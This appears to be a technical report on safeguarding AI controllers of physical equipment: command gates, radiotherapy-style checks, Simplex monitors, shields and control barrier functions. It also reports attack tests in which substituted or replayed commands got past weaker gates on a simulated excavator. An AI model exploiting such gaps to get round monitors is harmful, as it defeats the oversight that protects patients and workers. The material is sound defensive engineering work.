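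A check of the current state misses a pause that has already ended. Someone may have opened a guard, reached in and closed it again while the command was waiting. D'Agati and colleagues had the controller increase a version number whenever the line's state changed, and each command carried the version number its sender had relied on. The controller refused any command with an old number. After short pauses that had already ended, this check let through none of 1,000 commands, while the check without version numbers let through 285.

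Waiting for a person to approve a command gives the machine's state more time to change. In a production log that D'Agati and colleagues analysed, the state changed within an hour after 5% to 43% of decisions, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. It changed within a minute after usually less than 1% of decisions. A system that asks for approval should therefore check the state again after the person approves.

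Some state checks simulate what the command would do. Rafy's gate calculates the power flow that would follow each action and rejects any action that would overload a line or cut off part of the network. It stopped all 421 unsafe commands, but it judged them with the same simulation that had labelled them unsafe. When the lines could carry 20% less than the simulation assumed, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe commands. With errors of up to 20% in measured demand, it accepted about 6%.

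A check can allow for such errors by leaving a margin. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the head of a technology company, calculates the clear distance that a warehouse robot needs:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin

At 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear space to stop, assuming a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres. If a pallet blocks its view and only the nearest 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the check should reject the movement, even if the robot's map shows an empty aisle.

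For the pump, a rule against raising the rate when the patient is already deeply sedated would stop the faulty command. A rule based only on blood pressure might not, because the pressure would still be normal when the command arrived.

### Independent recalculation

A second program can calculate the infusion rate from the original data. For this patient, a prescription of 3 milligrams per kilogram an hour gives 210 milligrams an hour, or 21 mL/h. The program would accept a command for 20 mL/h and reject one for 200 mL/h.

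This works only if the two programs do not make the same mistake. If both take the drug's concentration from a table that wrongly lists 1 milligram per millilitre, the second program also calculates 210 mL/h and accepts the faulty command. The recalculation should therefore use different code and, where possible, different data, such as a concentration scanned from the syringe's label.

### How hospitals check radiotherapy plans

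Radiotherapy staff have long dealt with this problem. A treatment plan contains thousands of numbers for the beam-shaping leaves and the radiation from each angle. People cannot check these numbers by reading them, and errors in them have killed patients.

Hospitals mainly use two technical checks before radiation treatment. In independent dose calculation, a second program recalculates the dose from the plan and the patient's CT scan. In pre-treatment measurement, staff deliver the plan to a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient and contains radiation detectors. They compare the measured dose with the dose the planning software calculated for the phantom.

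In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (2023), Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues tested both checks on 30 sound head-and-neck plans and 30 faulty versions, each with at least one important dose wrong by 2% or more.

| Check | Faulty plans missed (of 30) | Sound plans flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, comparing doses to the target regions | 4 | 9 |
| Recalculation, comparing the dose point by point | 16 | 1 |
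| Measurement in a phantom | 7 | 9 |

The same recalculation missed either 4 or 16 faulty plans, depending on how the two doses were compared. The four missed in the better comparison all had errors in the software's model of the beam. Phantom measurement missed some of those too. It also missed errors in the density of the patient's tissue, because the phantom takes the place of the patient's body.

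Recalculation cannot detect when a machine delivers a correct plan wrongly. Wegener and colleagues left such faults out of their comparison, which favours recalculation. They also set the pass marks using the same 60 plans. On seven new faulty plans, recalculation with target doses missed one and measurement missed three.

A larger study, Kry's *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, found a much wider gap. It covered 337 treatments that hospitals had delivered to a standard phantom, of which only 18 were unacceptable. The hospitals' own measurements had flagged about 1 of the 18 (6%), and recalculation flagged about 13 (72%). According to the study's abstract, neither method detected modest errors well.

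A long record of passed checks may only mean that the check is insensitive. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* reports that 2.3% of radiotherapy plans failed measurement, and warns that a hospital with no failures may be using a method that can't detect errors. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* describes about 4,000 measurements that revealed no error serious enough to change a treatment. Staff had to repeat about 15% of the measurements, mostly because of problems with the measuring itself. The measurements also missed data-entry errors that staff later found by checking patients' charts.

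People also review the plans. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites two studies in which physicists' reviews caught 67% and 63% of errors. Combined with other checks, such as reviews by doctors and radiation therapists, these reviews caught 97%. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* reports that reaching 97% took seven layers of checks, most of which caught fewer than half of the errors. Weak checks can be strong together if they miss different errors. Seven independent checks that each caught 40% of errors would together catch about 97%, because all seven would miss only 0.6⁷, or about 3%.

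A hospital has time for these checks because it prepares a plan before treatment starts. When a pump gets a new command every minute, there is no time for a trial delivery, but software can repeat a dose calculation in a fraction of a second.

### Protecting the message

A correct command can still go wrong on its way to the equipment. Each kind of protection deals with a different problem:

| Protection | What it catches |
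|---|---|
| Checksum, a number calculated from the message | Accidental damage, such as one flipped bit that turns 20 into 148 |
| Authentication code, calculated with a secret key | Messages from an impostor, and deliberate changes |
| Sequence number | Commands that are missing, repeated or out of order |
| Time limit | Commands that arrive too late |

The time limit must allow for differences between the sender's and receiver's clocks. If they may differ by half a second, the receiver must reject a command with a five-second limit once it appears to be 4.5 seconds old.

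None of this protection would stop the tenfold command, because it comes from the right sender and arrives unaltered, once, and on time.

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter scheme on a simulated 30-ton excavator that takes instructions from a language model. Each approval expires, works only once, and applies to one exact movement. Just before the movement starts, the gate also checks that the operator's permission is still valid and that the arm has not moved too far from its expected position.

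The researchers tried 552 attacks, including repeated permits, swapped movements and permissions the operator had withdrawn. The full gate blocked them all and accepted all 120 legitimate commands. A simpler gate let 120 attacks through. It checked everything at approval, but at the start of the movement it checked only that the permit was genuine, unexpired and unused. A gate that checked only whether the machine could physically make the movement let 504 through, the same number that got through with no gate.

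### Interlocks in hardware

All of these software checks fail if a command can reach the motor by another route, or if the checking software crashes. Rafy's guarantee, for example, assumes that every command passes through the gate. A hardware interlock does not need that assumption. In a pump, a separate circuit could cut power to the motor above a certain speed, whatever the software commands.

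The interlock catches a runaway motor and gross errors, but it usually has one fixed threshold for every use. If the pump sometimes has to deliver fluids at 500 mL/h, the interlock would also allow propofol at 200 mL/h. The last limit is then the size of the syringe. A 50 mL syringe holds 500 mg of propofol and would be empty after 15 minutes at that rate. A smaller syringe would limit the harm further, but nurses would have to change it more often.

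### Comparing the action with the command

Equipment can also fail to carry out a correct command. *PLCWorld* (2026), a test of controller programs written by language models, gives the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then lifts without checking that the gripper is holding anything. Read-back would fix this by requiring a sensor to confirm the grip before the lift.

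Read-back catches stuck valves, slipping motors and lost commands. The sensor should measure the result as directly as possible. A flow sensor near the patient would reveal a leaking tube that a count of the pump motor's turns would miss. In radiotherapy, log files record the measured positions of the machine's leaves, but a badly calibrated position sensor could make a wrong position look right.

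Read-back would not catch the tenfold error. The pump receives a command for 200 mL/h, delivers 200 and reports 200.

### A command that passes every check

Suppose the engineers have fixed the unit error. The patient stirs, and the model raises the rate from 20 to 22 mL/h. An anaesthetist injected an opioid by hand ten minutes earlier but has not yet recorded it. The two drugs together can slow the patient's breathing dangerously.

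The command has the right form and units. It raises the rate by only 10%, to 22 mL/h, which is below 40 mL/h and keeps the hourly total under 300 milligrams. The patient's breathing and blood pressure are still normal. The second program calculates 21 mL/h, which is close enough. The message is intact, the motor is well below its maximum speed, and the pump delivers exactly 22 mL/h.

More checks of the same kind would not help, because the injection is missing from the data they all use. The best remaining protection is a separate breathing monitor that pauses the pump when breathing slows, although by then the patient already has both drugs in the blood. An advisory system might do better here if it showed its suggestion to the anaesthetist who had just given the injection, because they would have a good reason to reject it.

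### Making unreadable outputs reviewable

People can review commands meant for machines more easily if software first shows their physical effects. In radiotherapy, for example, a dose map turns thousands of collimator leaf positions into a picture of how much radiation each part of the body will receive. The same approach works for simpler commands.

| Output | Translation | What the translation may leave out |
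|---|---|---|
| Pump rate of 200 mL/h | 2,000 mg an hour, ten times the current rate; syringe empty in 15 minutes | Drugs that someone gave by hand |
| Robot movement in seven numbers | An animation of the arm's path | An object that the camera cannot see |
| Machine-tool code | A preview of the cut and the finished part | A clamp that someone has moved |
| Valve opening of 60% | Tank full in 12 minutes | A leak |

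A simulation can also preview a whole sequence of commands, which helps when each command looks harmless alone but the full sequence does not. Simulation takes time, so it suits a machining job better than a robot that corrects its grip many times a second.

For fast systems, people can approve a plan or an operating range instead of each command. A doctor might allow a pump to run between 15 and 25 mL/h for the next two hours, and software can enforce that range. If the system sends one command a minute, the doctor makes one decision instead of 120. But the doctor has to judge whether every rate in the range would be safe for the patient, including 25 mL/h for the full two hours.

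*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an assistant that writes controller programs. The assistant can give advice, and it displays code when an engineer asks for it. The engineer must start each compilation and approve the program before it goes to the controller. The program then issues commands by itself.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened, and Or recommends recording the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the limits in force, the decision and any fallback. The raw command belongs in the log too, because a translation may be wrong. CISA and its partner agencies advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

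A log is also more useful if nobody can change it undetected. In Rafy's system, each record includes a code calculated from the record before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. To detect a complete rewrite of the log, investigators also need a trusted copy of a recent code, stored separately.

### When the translation does not match the command

A clear translation could make a dangerous command more convincing. The model's own explanation is the least reliable kind, because nothing ensures that it matches the command. For example, the pump's model could write "keeping sedation steady" beside a command for 200 mL/h. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

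It is safer for separate software to decode the exact command that the equipment will receive, but the decoder can repeat the original mistake. If it assumes a concentration of 1 milligram per millilitre, it will display "200 mg an hour", which is what the doctor expects to see.

The equipment might also receive a different command from the one the person reviewed. In one of the excavator tests, the operator had approved dumping at one site, and an attacker substituted a movement to a different site. The new movement was feasible and permitted in itself, so simpler gates accepted it. The full gate compared its digital fingerprint with that of the approved movement and rejected it. When Heydari Shahna and colleagues removed this comparison, 48 attacks succeeded.

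A preview can be inaccurate even if it matches the command exactly. For example, a simulation with the wrong equipment ratings can show a safe result for an unsafe command. Engineers should therefore test translations with commands whose effects they know, including faulty commands, and compare the display with what the equipment does on a test bench. For the pump, they could collect the fluid in a measuring cylinder.

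### False rejections and delay

Strict checks also block good commands. If each of seven checks wrongly rejected one command in 1,000, a pump receiving one command a minute would have about ten false rejections a day, which could lead to alarm fatigue.

Many false rejections come from checks that are too strict. On the excavator, the arm always shifted slightly between a command's approval and its start. A gate that required exactly the same position would have rejected all 52 delayed movements in the tests with a loaded bucket. Allowing a small tolerance solved this.

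Version numbers cause a similar problem if they change whenever any sensor on the machine reports a new value. The check then rejects a share of good commands roughly equal to the number of updates per second multiplied by the time in seconds between reading the version and comparing it. At 100 updates a second and 8.6 milliseconds, the estimate is 86%. D'Agati and colleagues measured 99% under these conditions on a small computer. When the version changed only if one of the command's own conditions became true or false, the check rejected no good commands.

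Filters that judge only the wording of a command can miss dangerous commands and flag harmless ones. Taukoor and colleagues tested two such filters. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

The checks are often fast. Rafy's simulation usually took less than half a millisecond on a 14-node test network, although a real grid is much larger. D'Agati and colleagues' system took about 6 milliseconds on small computers. That delay hardly matters for a pump, but it would use up most of the time available to a robot that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds. Time limits also need care, because the equipment rejects every command if the limit is shorter than the normal network delay.

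### What the equipment should do after a rejection

A rejected command leaves the equipment without a new instruction, so engineers must decide in advance what happens next. One option is to change the command to the nearest permitted value. For the pump, that would reduce 200 mL/h to 40 mL/h, which is still twice the right rate, and it might hide the fault. A small excess may be worth correcting automatically, but a large one suggests something is broken and should cause a rejection and an alarm. More advanced methods, such as barrier functions and switching to a backup controller, rely on a mathematical model of the equipment.

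Another option is to continue with the last accepted command. The pump could stay at 20 mL/h and alert a nurse. This is reasonable for a few minutes, but the pump should then switch to its fallback mode because the patient's needs change.

Stopping a heavy machine can be difficult. In the excavator simulation, the operator closed the dumping site after the arm had started moving. Without supervision, the machine dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil there. Freezing the arm's target position reduced the maximum to 0.24 cubic metres, but when the arm was swinging with a full load, it swung back by as much as 25 degrees and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. A planned, gradual stop let slightly more soil fall, up to 0.33 cubic metres, but the arm settled within 2.1 seconds and hardly swung back. The researchers paused the simulation for the roughly 0.14 seconds it took to plan the stop, but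 a real excavator would keep moving during that time.

Commands to stop usually need different treatment from commands to start. D'Agati and colleagues let ordinary stop commands skip the checks, so that the checks cannot wrongly block them. A stop also has to cancel earlier commands that are still waiting to run. This rule reduced the number of restart commands that took effect after the stop from 238 of 330 to none.

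Letting every stop command through would be wrong for equipment with no safe state, such as a pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure. The pump could pause when told to but sound an alarm immediately, then restart at a preset rate unless a nurse confirms within a minute that the pause was intended.

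## What mathematical proofs can guarantee about a supervised controller

A mathematical proof can show that equipment will stay safe over time if the proof's assumptions hold, which checks on single commands cannot do. Engineers can rarely prove much about a large neural network, so they usually prove something about a simpler system that supervises it. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor limits or replaces an untrusted controller's commands during operation.

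### The Simplex design

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance with three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the equipment safe. A monitor switches between the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally wanted Simplex as a safe way to test new controllers and update software on running equipment. Engineers have to design the monitor's switching rule separately for each system.

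Sha, the computer scientist who originated Simplex, describes its logic in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. It is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. The monitor can more easily check whether the backup could still cope after the command, and it lets the command through if so.

Sha's examples include a painkiller pump that a patient operates after surgery. The patient is a controller that nobody can verify, and the pump has to be safe however often they press the button. In the Boeing 777, a sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, and a second uses control laws from the older 747. The first should keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

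### Handing over while the backup can still recover

Suppose an AI controller fills a tank whose level must not exceed 10 m. The level is rising at 0.8 m a minute. The backup controller takes a minute to close the valve at a steady speed, and the level rises another 0.4 m in that time. If the monitor switches to the backup only when the level reaches 9.7 m, the level will exceed the limit even though every reading up to then was within it.

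The monitor therefore has to hand over by 9.6 m. If it checks the level only every 15 seconds, the level can rise 0.2 m between checks, so the threshold has to be 9.4 m. The right threshold also depends on the flow. With the level rising at u metres a minute and a valve that can slow the rise by r metres a minute every minute, the backup can recover only if

level + u² / (2r) ≤ 10.

Here r is 0.8. At half the flow, the level rises only another 0.1 m while the valve shuts, so the monitor could wait until the level reaches 9.9 m before closing it.

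*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that are within the limits now from states from which the equipment can stay within them. A car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The monitor has to keep the equipment in the second, smaller set of states.

Engineers can calculate this set in advance. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, using functions that mark a boundary the equipment cannot cross while the backup controls it. For complicated equipment, the calculation may be too hard. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the state each command would lead to, and accept the command only if the simulation ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are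 more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. If the tank's monitor returned control as soon as the level dropped below 9.4 m, the valve might open and shut repeatedly and wear out. Returning control at a lower level, such as 9 m, would prevent this.

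### Shielding

A shield blocks any action that would break a formal rule or make breaking it unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. A rule can set a limit, such as a tank never holding less than one litre, or a duration, such as a valve staying open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

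Rules can interact. Suppose the tank's pump must run for at least three minutes once it starts, and it raises the level by 0.5 m a minute. Starting the pump at 9 m breaks no rule at that moment, but the controller must then either let the level reach 10.5 m, which is over the limit, or stop the pump before the three minutes are up.

The 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how software finds such traps by working backwards. Every level above 10 m is unsafe. A level above 9.5 m with one minute of pumping left is dangerous because it leads to an unsafe one. A level above 9 m with two minutes left, or above 8.5 m with three, is dangerous for the same reason. The software continues until it finds no more dangerous states. The shield then stops the AI from starting the pump above 8.5 m.

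The shield can give the AI a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the AI's chosen action and replace it if it is forbidden. Either way, the shield needs a model of how the equipment and its surroundings can behave, though the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. Current methods handle models with billions of states, which may still be too few for some real applications.

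An absolute guarantee covers everything the model allows the surroundings to do, however unlikely. This can be too strict, because a sensor failure is always possible. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold.

The total risk can exceed that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% over four steps and one action carries a 6% risk each time. The shield allows the action because the AI could choose safer ones afterwards. At the next step, it repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken, and allows the action again. An AI that took the action four times would run a total risk of about 22%.

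A shield cannot guarantee safety when no safe action exists. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to prove in advance that a shield will always find a safe action, including when the rules depend on past events. The method was tested on a navigation problem and a simulated group of moving particles.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits a command gradually, so switching controllers may be unnecessary. Engineers choose a function h of the equipment's state x that is positive within the safe limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

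In theory, the equipment stays in the safe set if h never falls when it is zero. But a rule that applies only exactly at the limit is of little practical use. Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter rule that applies throughout the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here α is a positive number that the engineers choose. h is allowed to fall quickly far from the limit, where it is large, but only slowly close to the limit and not at all at the limit.

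A short calculation shows why this is enough. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

To turn the rule into a limit on commands, engineers need a model of the equipment. A common form is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the equipment does by itself and g describes the effect of the command u. The rule then becomes

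∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ∇h describes how h changes with each part of the state. A safety filter picks the command closest to the AI's request that satisfies this inequality. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the filter in this form. It is quick to compute, because u appears only to the first power.

### The tank with a safety filter

For the tank, x is the level in metres and h = 10 − x. Assume for now that the valve responds instantly, so that the level rises at exactly the commanded rate u. Then dh/dt = −u, and with α at 0.5 per minute the rule becomes

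u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − x).

At 9 m, the permitted rise is 0.5 m a minute. If the AI requests 0.8 m a minute, the filter cuts it to 0.5. The limit falls to 0.25 m a minute at 9.5 m and to zero at 10 m. Below 8.4 m, a request for 0.8 m a minute passes unchanged.

At 0.8 m a minute, the tank would rise from 8.4 to 9.9 m in 1.9 minutes, but the filter lengthens this to 5.5 minutes. A larger α would reduce the delay, because the filter would start to act closer to the limit, but the valve would then have to close faster.

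Suppose the level sensor reads 0.2 m low. When the true level is 10 m, the sensor reads 9.8 m and the filter still permits a rise of 0.1 m a minute. The level can therefore approach 10.2 m even though the filter is working as designed.

The repair is to subtract the largest possible sensor error from the limit:

u ≤ 0.5 × (9.8 − reading)

With the sensor reading 0.2 m low, the true level now stays below 10 m. With an accurate sensor it stays below 9.8 m, so the margin leaves 2% of the tank's height unused. No margin of this kind helps if the sensor sticks. If it stuck at 9 m, the filter with the margin would keep permitting a rise of 0.4 m a minute, and the level would pass the limit within three minutes.

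### What the proofs assume

The same tank shows how each assumption can fail. The table uses the original filter, without the margin for sensor error.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process model | Liquid in a long pipe keeps arriving after the valve shuts | The level passes 10 m by the height that the liquid adds | Count the liquid in the pipe as part of the level |
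| Sensors | The reading is 0.2 m low | The level approaches 10.2 m | Lower the limit by 0.2 m |
| Disturbances | Rain adds 0.1 m a minute | The level keeps rising even with the valve shut | Add a drain, and subtract 0.1 from the permitted rise |
| Actuator limits | The valve takes a minute to close and α is 8 | The filter first acts at 9.9 m and the level reaches 10.3 m | Use a smaller α, or include the flow in h |
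| Timing | The filter recalculates only every three minutes | A rise of 0.5 m a minute from 9 m reaches 10.5 m | Recalculate at least every two minutes |

Some errors do less harm. For example, if the tank narrows and the level rises twice as fast as commanded, a filter that recalculates continuously still keeps the level below 10 m, because it responds to the higher measured level by cutting the flow sooner.

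A guarantee also requires a known maximum for disturbances. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, with disturbances, a standard filter may guarantee only that the system stays within a somewhat larger set of states than intended. For example, if the tank had a drain but the filter did not allow for rain, the level could approach 10.2 m. With the sensor error as well, it could approach 10.4 m, so engineers have to add such margins together. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that their filter keeps an industrial system within its constraints if disturbances stay within set bounds. They also offer a faster, learned approximation for systems with little computing time, but the proof covers only the exact version.

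Two safety rules can also conflict. If the tank supplied cooling water to a reactor, it might need at least 0.3 m of fresh water a minute. When the water level is 9.6 m, the filter permits only 0.2 m a minute, so no command satisfies both rules. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that engineers can run beforehand to find where safety rules and actuator limits conflict. The tests apply to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

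A safe system may still fail to do its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can create new resting points or endless cycles. A robot whose goal lies behind a pillar might get stuck in front of the pillar, because every permitted command close to the requested one leaves it where it is.

Finally, a proof covers only the hazards its rules address. The tank's filter would let the AI fill the tank with the wrong chemical, as long as the level stayed below 10 m. The rules have to come from a hazard analysis, so the proof won't cover any hazard that the analysts missed.

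### Tests on real equipment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter aircraft is a runtime assurance system with a long record, in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. The system took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

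The designers worked hard to avoid needless interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot expected that pilots would switch the system off after a single false recovery.

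Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%. It is also required not to act during landing, during aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. So even with a perfect proof about the recovery manoeuvre, some flights would be unprotected.

The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets outside users run programs on its small robots over the internet. Its staff cannot check every program, so a filter based on control barrier functions changes commands that would make robots collide. A plant that runs a vendor's neural network is in a similar situation, but the Robotarium's robots are easier to model than most plants, and its arena measures only 12 by 14 feet.

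In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a physical path-following robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples. The robot stayed safe both in the tests with the learned controller and when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. Their monitor chooses among several backup controllers, which widens the range of states in which the learned controller may stay in control.

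Researchers disagree about which design gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter (abrupt, repeated switching) with Simplex and smooth corrections with barrier filters. Jäger and colleagues say that safety filters introduce chatter. Plant operators should therefore test their own designs for wear on valves and motors.

There are few figures for how often a monitor interrupts a learned controller on real equipment, or how much this reduces performance. The F-16 figures cannot replace them, because a pilot rarely flies toward the ground, while an AI trained to fill tanks quickly may spend much of its time near the limit. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the backup is in control, how much the monitor changes commands, and whether the monitor acts when the equipment is still far from its limits. A buyer could ask a vendor for these three measurements and for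 the amount of output lost to the monitor's interventions.

### The argument that the AI need not be trusted

The argument for relying on a conventional monitor is that it keeps the equipment safe whatever the AI commands. The monitor checks every command before it reaches the equipment and accepts it only if the backup controller could still keep the equipment safe afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over. The proof therefore does not depend on how the AI works.

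Sha illustrates this with a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A supervising program lets the fast one rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

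A major benefit is that retraining the AI does not invalidate the proof, whereas it can restart the count of failure-free test hours.

The monitor must be protected from the AI. Sha lists three properties to verify: the AI's faults cannot corrupt the monitor or backup, both always run in time, and both work correctly despite the faults the designers allowed for. Ladkin (2024) adds in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that any safety function has to sit between an adaptive AI controller and the actuators.

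Engineers also have to check the supervisor itself. They can divide this work by giving each part a contract. In the tank example, the sensor's contract might limit its error to 0.2 m. The filter's proof assumes this limit and guarantees a safe command, provided that the valve responds in time. If the plant replaces the sensor, engineers need to check only whether the new one meets the same limit.

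Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, so the AI's quality still matters. Runtime assurance also brings extra cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. They advise using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

### Systems driven by large models

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to language models and robot models too large to verify. It separates a model's capability from its authority. The model can propose any action, but its proposals affect the equipment only while the monitor's conditions hold. A shield can correct a single bad action. If the system's uncertainty about its surroundings becomes too high, a verified safe controller takes over.

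Some of those conditions would come from testing. Tests might show, for example, that a robot's vision becomes unreliable in dim light, and engineers could then set the monitor to switch controllers below a certain brightness. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold rests on empirical evidence and is not a formal guarantee.

A language model could also help write the monitor by translating a plant's written procedures into formal rules, and separate software could check each rule for consistency. But a consistent rule can still omit an exception that the procedure contains. For example, the software could prove that the liquid level in a tank never exceeds 10 m without revealing that the procedure sets a limit of 8 m for one hazardous liquid. People therefore have to review the rules as well.

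*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a software "harness" for robots. The harness modifies or rejects commands outside a safe range, stops the AI from taking computing time that essential controls need, and transfers control to a fallback when conditions become unfamiliar. Protecting computing time matters for large models because a monitor that runs late may be useless.

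The two researchers' safe range is learned from simulated hazards, so a filter could guarantee only that the robot stays within that range, which might be wrong. They plan to test the approach in simulation. The excavator simulation by Heydari Shahna and colleagues is further along, but its gate checks permissions and whether movements are feasible, and does not prove that the machine will stay safe.

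### Equipment with no safe state

Simplex needs a backup that can keep the equipment safe. The simplest backup is to stop the equipment, but a ventilator cannot safely stop. Critics can fairly argue that Simplex is of little use for equipment that has no safe state.

A backup can keep equipment running in a safer mode instead of stopping it. An aeroplane, for example, cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in a clear area. A ventilator's backup could deliver a fixed number of breaths a minute, at a volume that a clinician has set for that patient. The monitor would switch to this mode while the fixed breaths could still reverse any harm done by the AI's settings.

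The hard part is proving that the backup works. An engineer can measure how fast a tank fills, but no equation reliably predicts how an ill patient's lungs will change overnight. A proof would need limits on those changes, and a patient who develops a blocked airway may exceed them.

A weaker guarantee, such as the time-limited ones Hobbs and colleagues mention, may still be useful. A ventilator's designers might prove that the fixed mode keeps oxygen high enough for 15 minutes in patients within stated limits, and add an alarm that brings a clinician before that time is up. The guarantee would then depend on having enough staff to respond in time, as well as on the proof.

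### Hazards that only learned perception can detect

A monitor can act only on what its sensors detect. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. The reasoning that follows may be formally correct, but it assumes no pedestrian is there. Similarly, in a factory, a barrier function designed to keep a robot arm a metre from every person cannot protect a person the system does not detect.

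A conventional sensor can often protect people without recognising them. A light curtain, for example, stops the robot whether a person or a cardboard box crosses it. Designers can also limit a robot's speed and force so that contact is unlikely to injure anyone. These measures become less practical when a robot has to work beside people, lift heavy loads or distinguish a patient's arm from a pillow.

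*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception by pairing learned perception with a simpler, verifiable method. The two cooperate more closely than the controllers in ordinary Simplex do, which could reduce needless stops. However, a proof can cover a hazard only if the verifiable method detects it.

### Should AI perform safety functions?

Some engineers would let a learned system perform the safety function itself, under stricter assurance. If no conventional sensor can detect a hazard, people would otherwise have no automatic protection from it. EU machinery law already allows this, with stricter assessment.

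Ladkin explains that the assurance is hard to provide because the methods in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and because statistical testing of safety software is controversial. Yet developers already use learned vision for its capabilities in automated road vehicles, where a mistake can kill.

If the detector catches all of 300 independent test approaches by people, the 3/n rule for failure-free tests supports a modest claim that it misses at most about 1 in 100. The tests would have to cover the lighting, clothing and postures that occur in the real plant. The detector should also use a different camera and different training data from the model that moves the arm, or both may miss the same person.

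How much evidence a detector needs depends on what it can do. If it can only add stops, and a light curtain still works independently, missing a person leaves the existing protection in place and a false alarm reduces production slightly. A detector that replaces the curtain, or that lets the robot speed up whenever it detects nobody, needs much more evidence, because every miss removes protection that the plant would otherwise have had.

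Where stopping is dangerous, even a detector that can only add stops needs strong evidence. A false alarm could make a robot freeze while it is supporting a patient's weight. The designers would need a backup that lowers the patient gently, and a proof or thorough tests showing that it can do so from any position the robot might reach.

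## Trials of AI controllers in plants, patients and robots

A proof about a controller holds only if the real equipment matches the proof's assumptions, and a trial can show where the two differ. Engineers and doctors have tried learned controllers in data centres, a chemical plant, hospitals and car factories. Most trials measured how well the controller performed, such as how much energy it saved. It is much harder to measure how often a controller would hurt someone, partly because the plants kept their other protection running during the trials.

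### Google's data centres, from advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that used a learned model to recommend cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked the settings and then applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which uses a learned model to control the cooling directly in several data centres.

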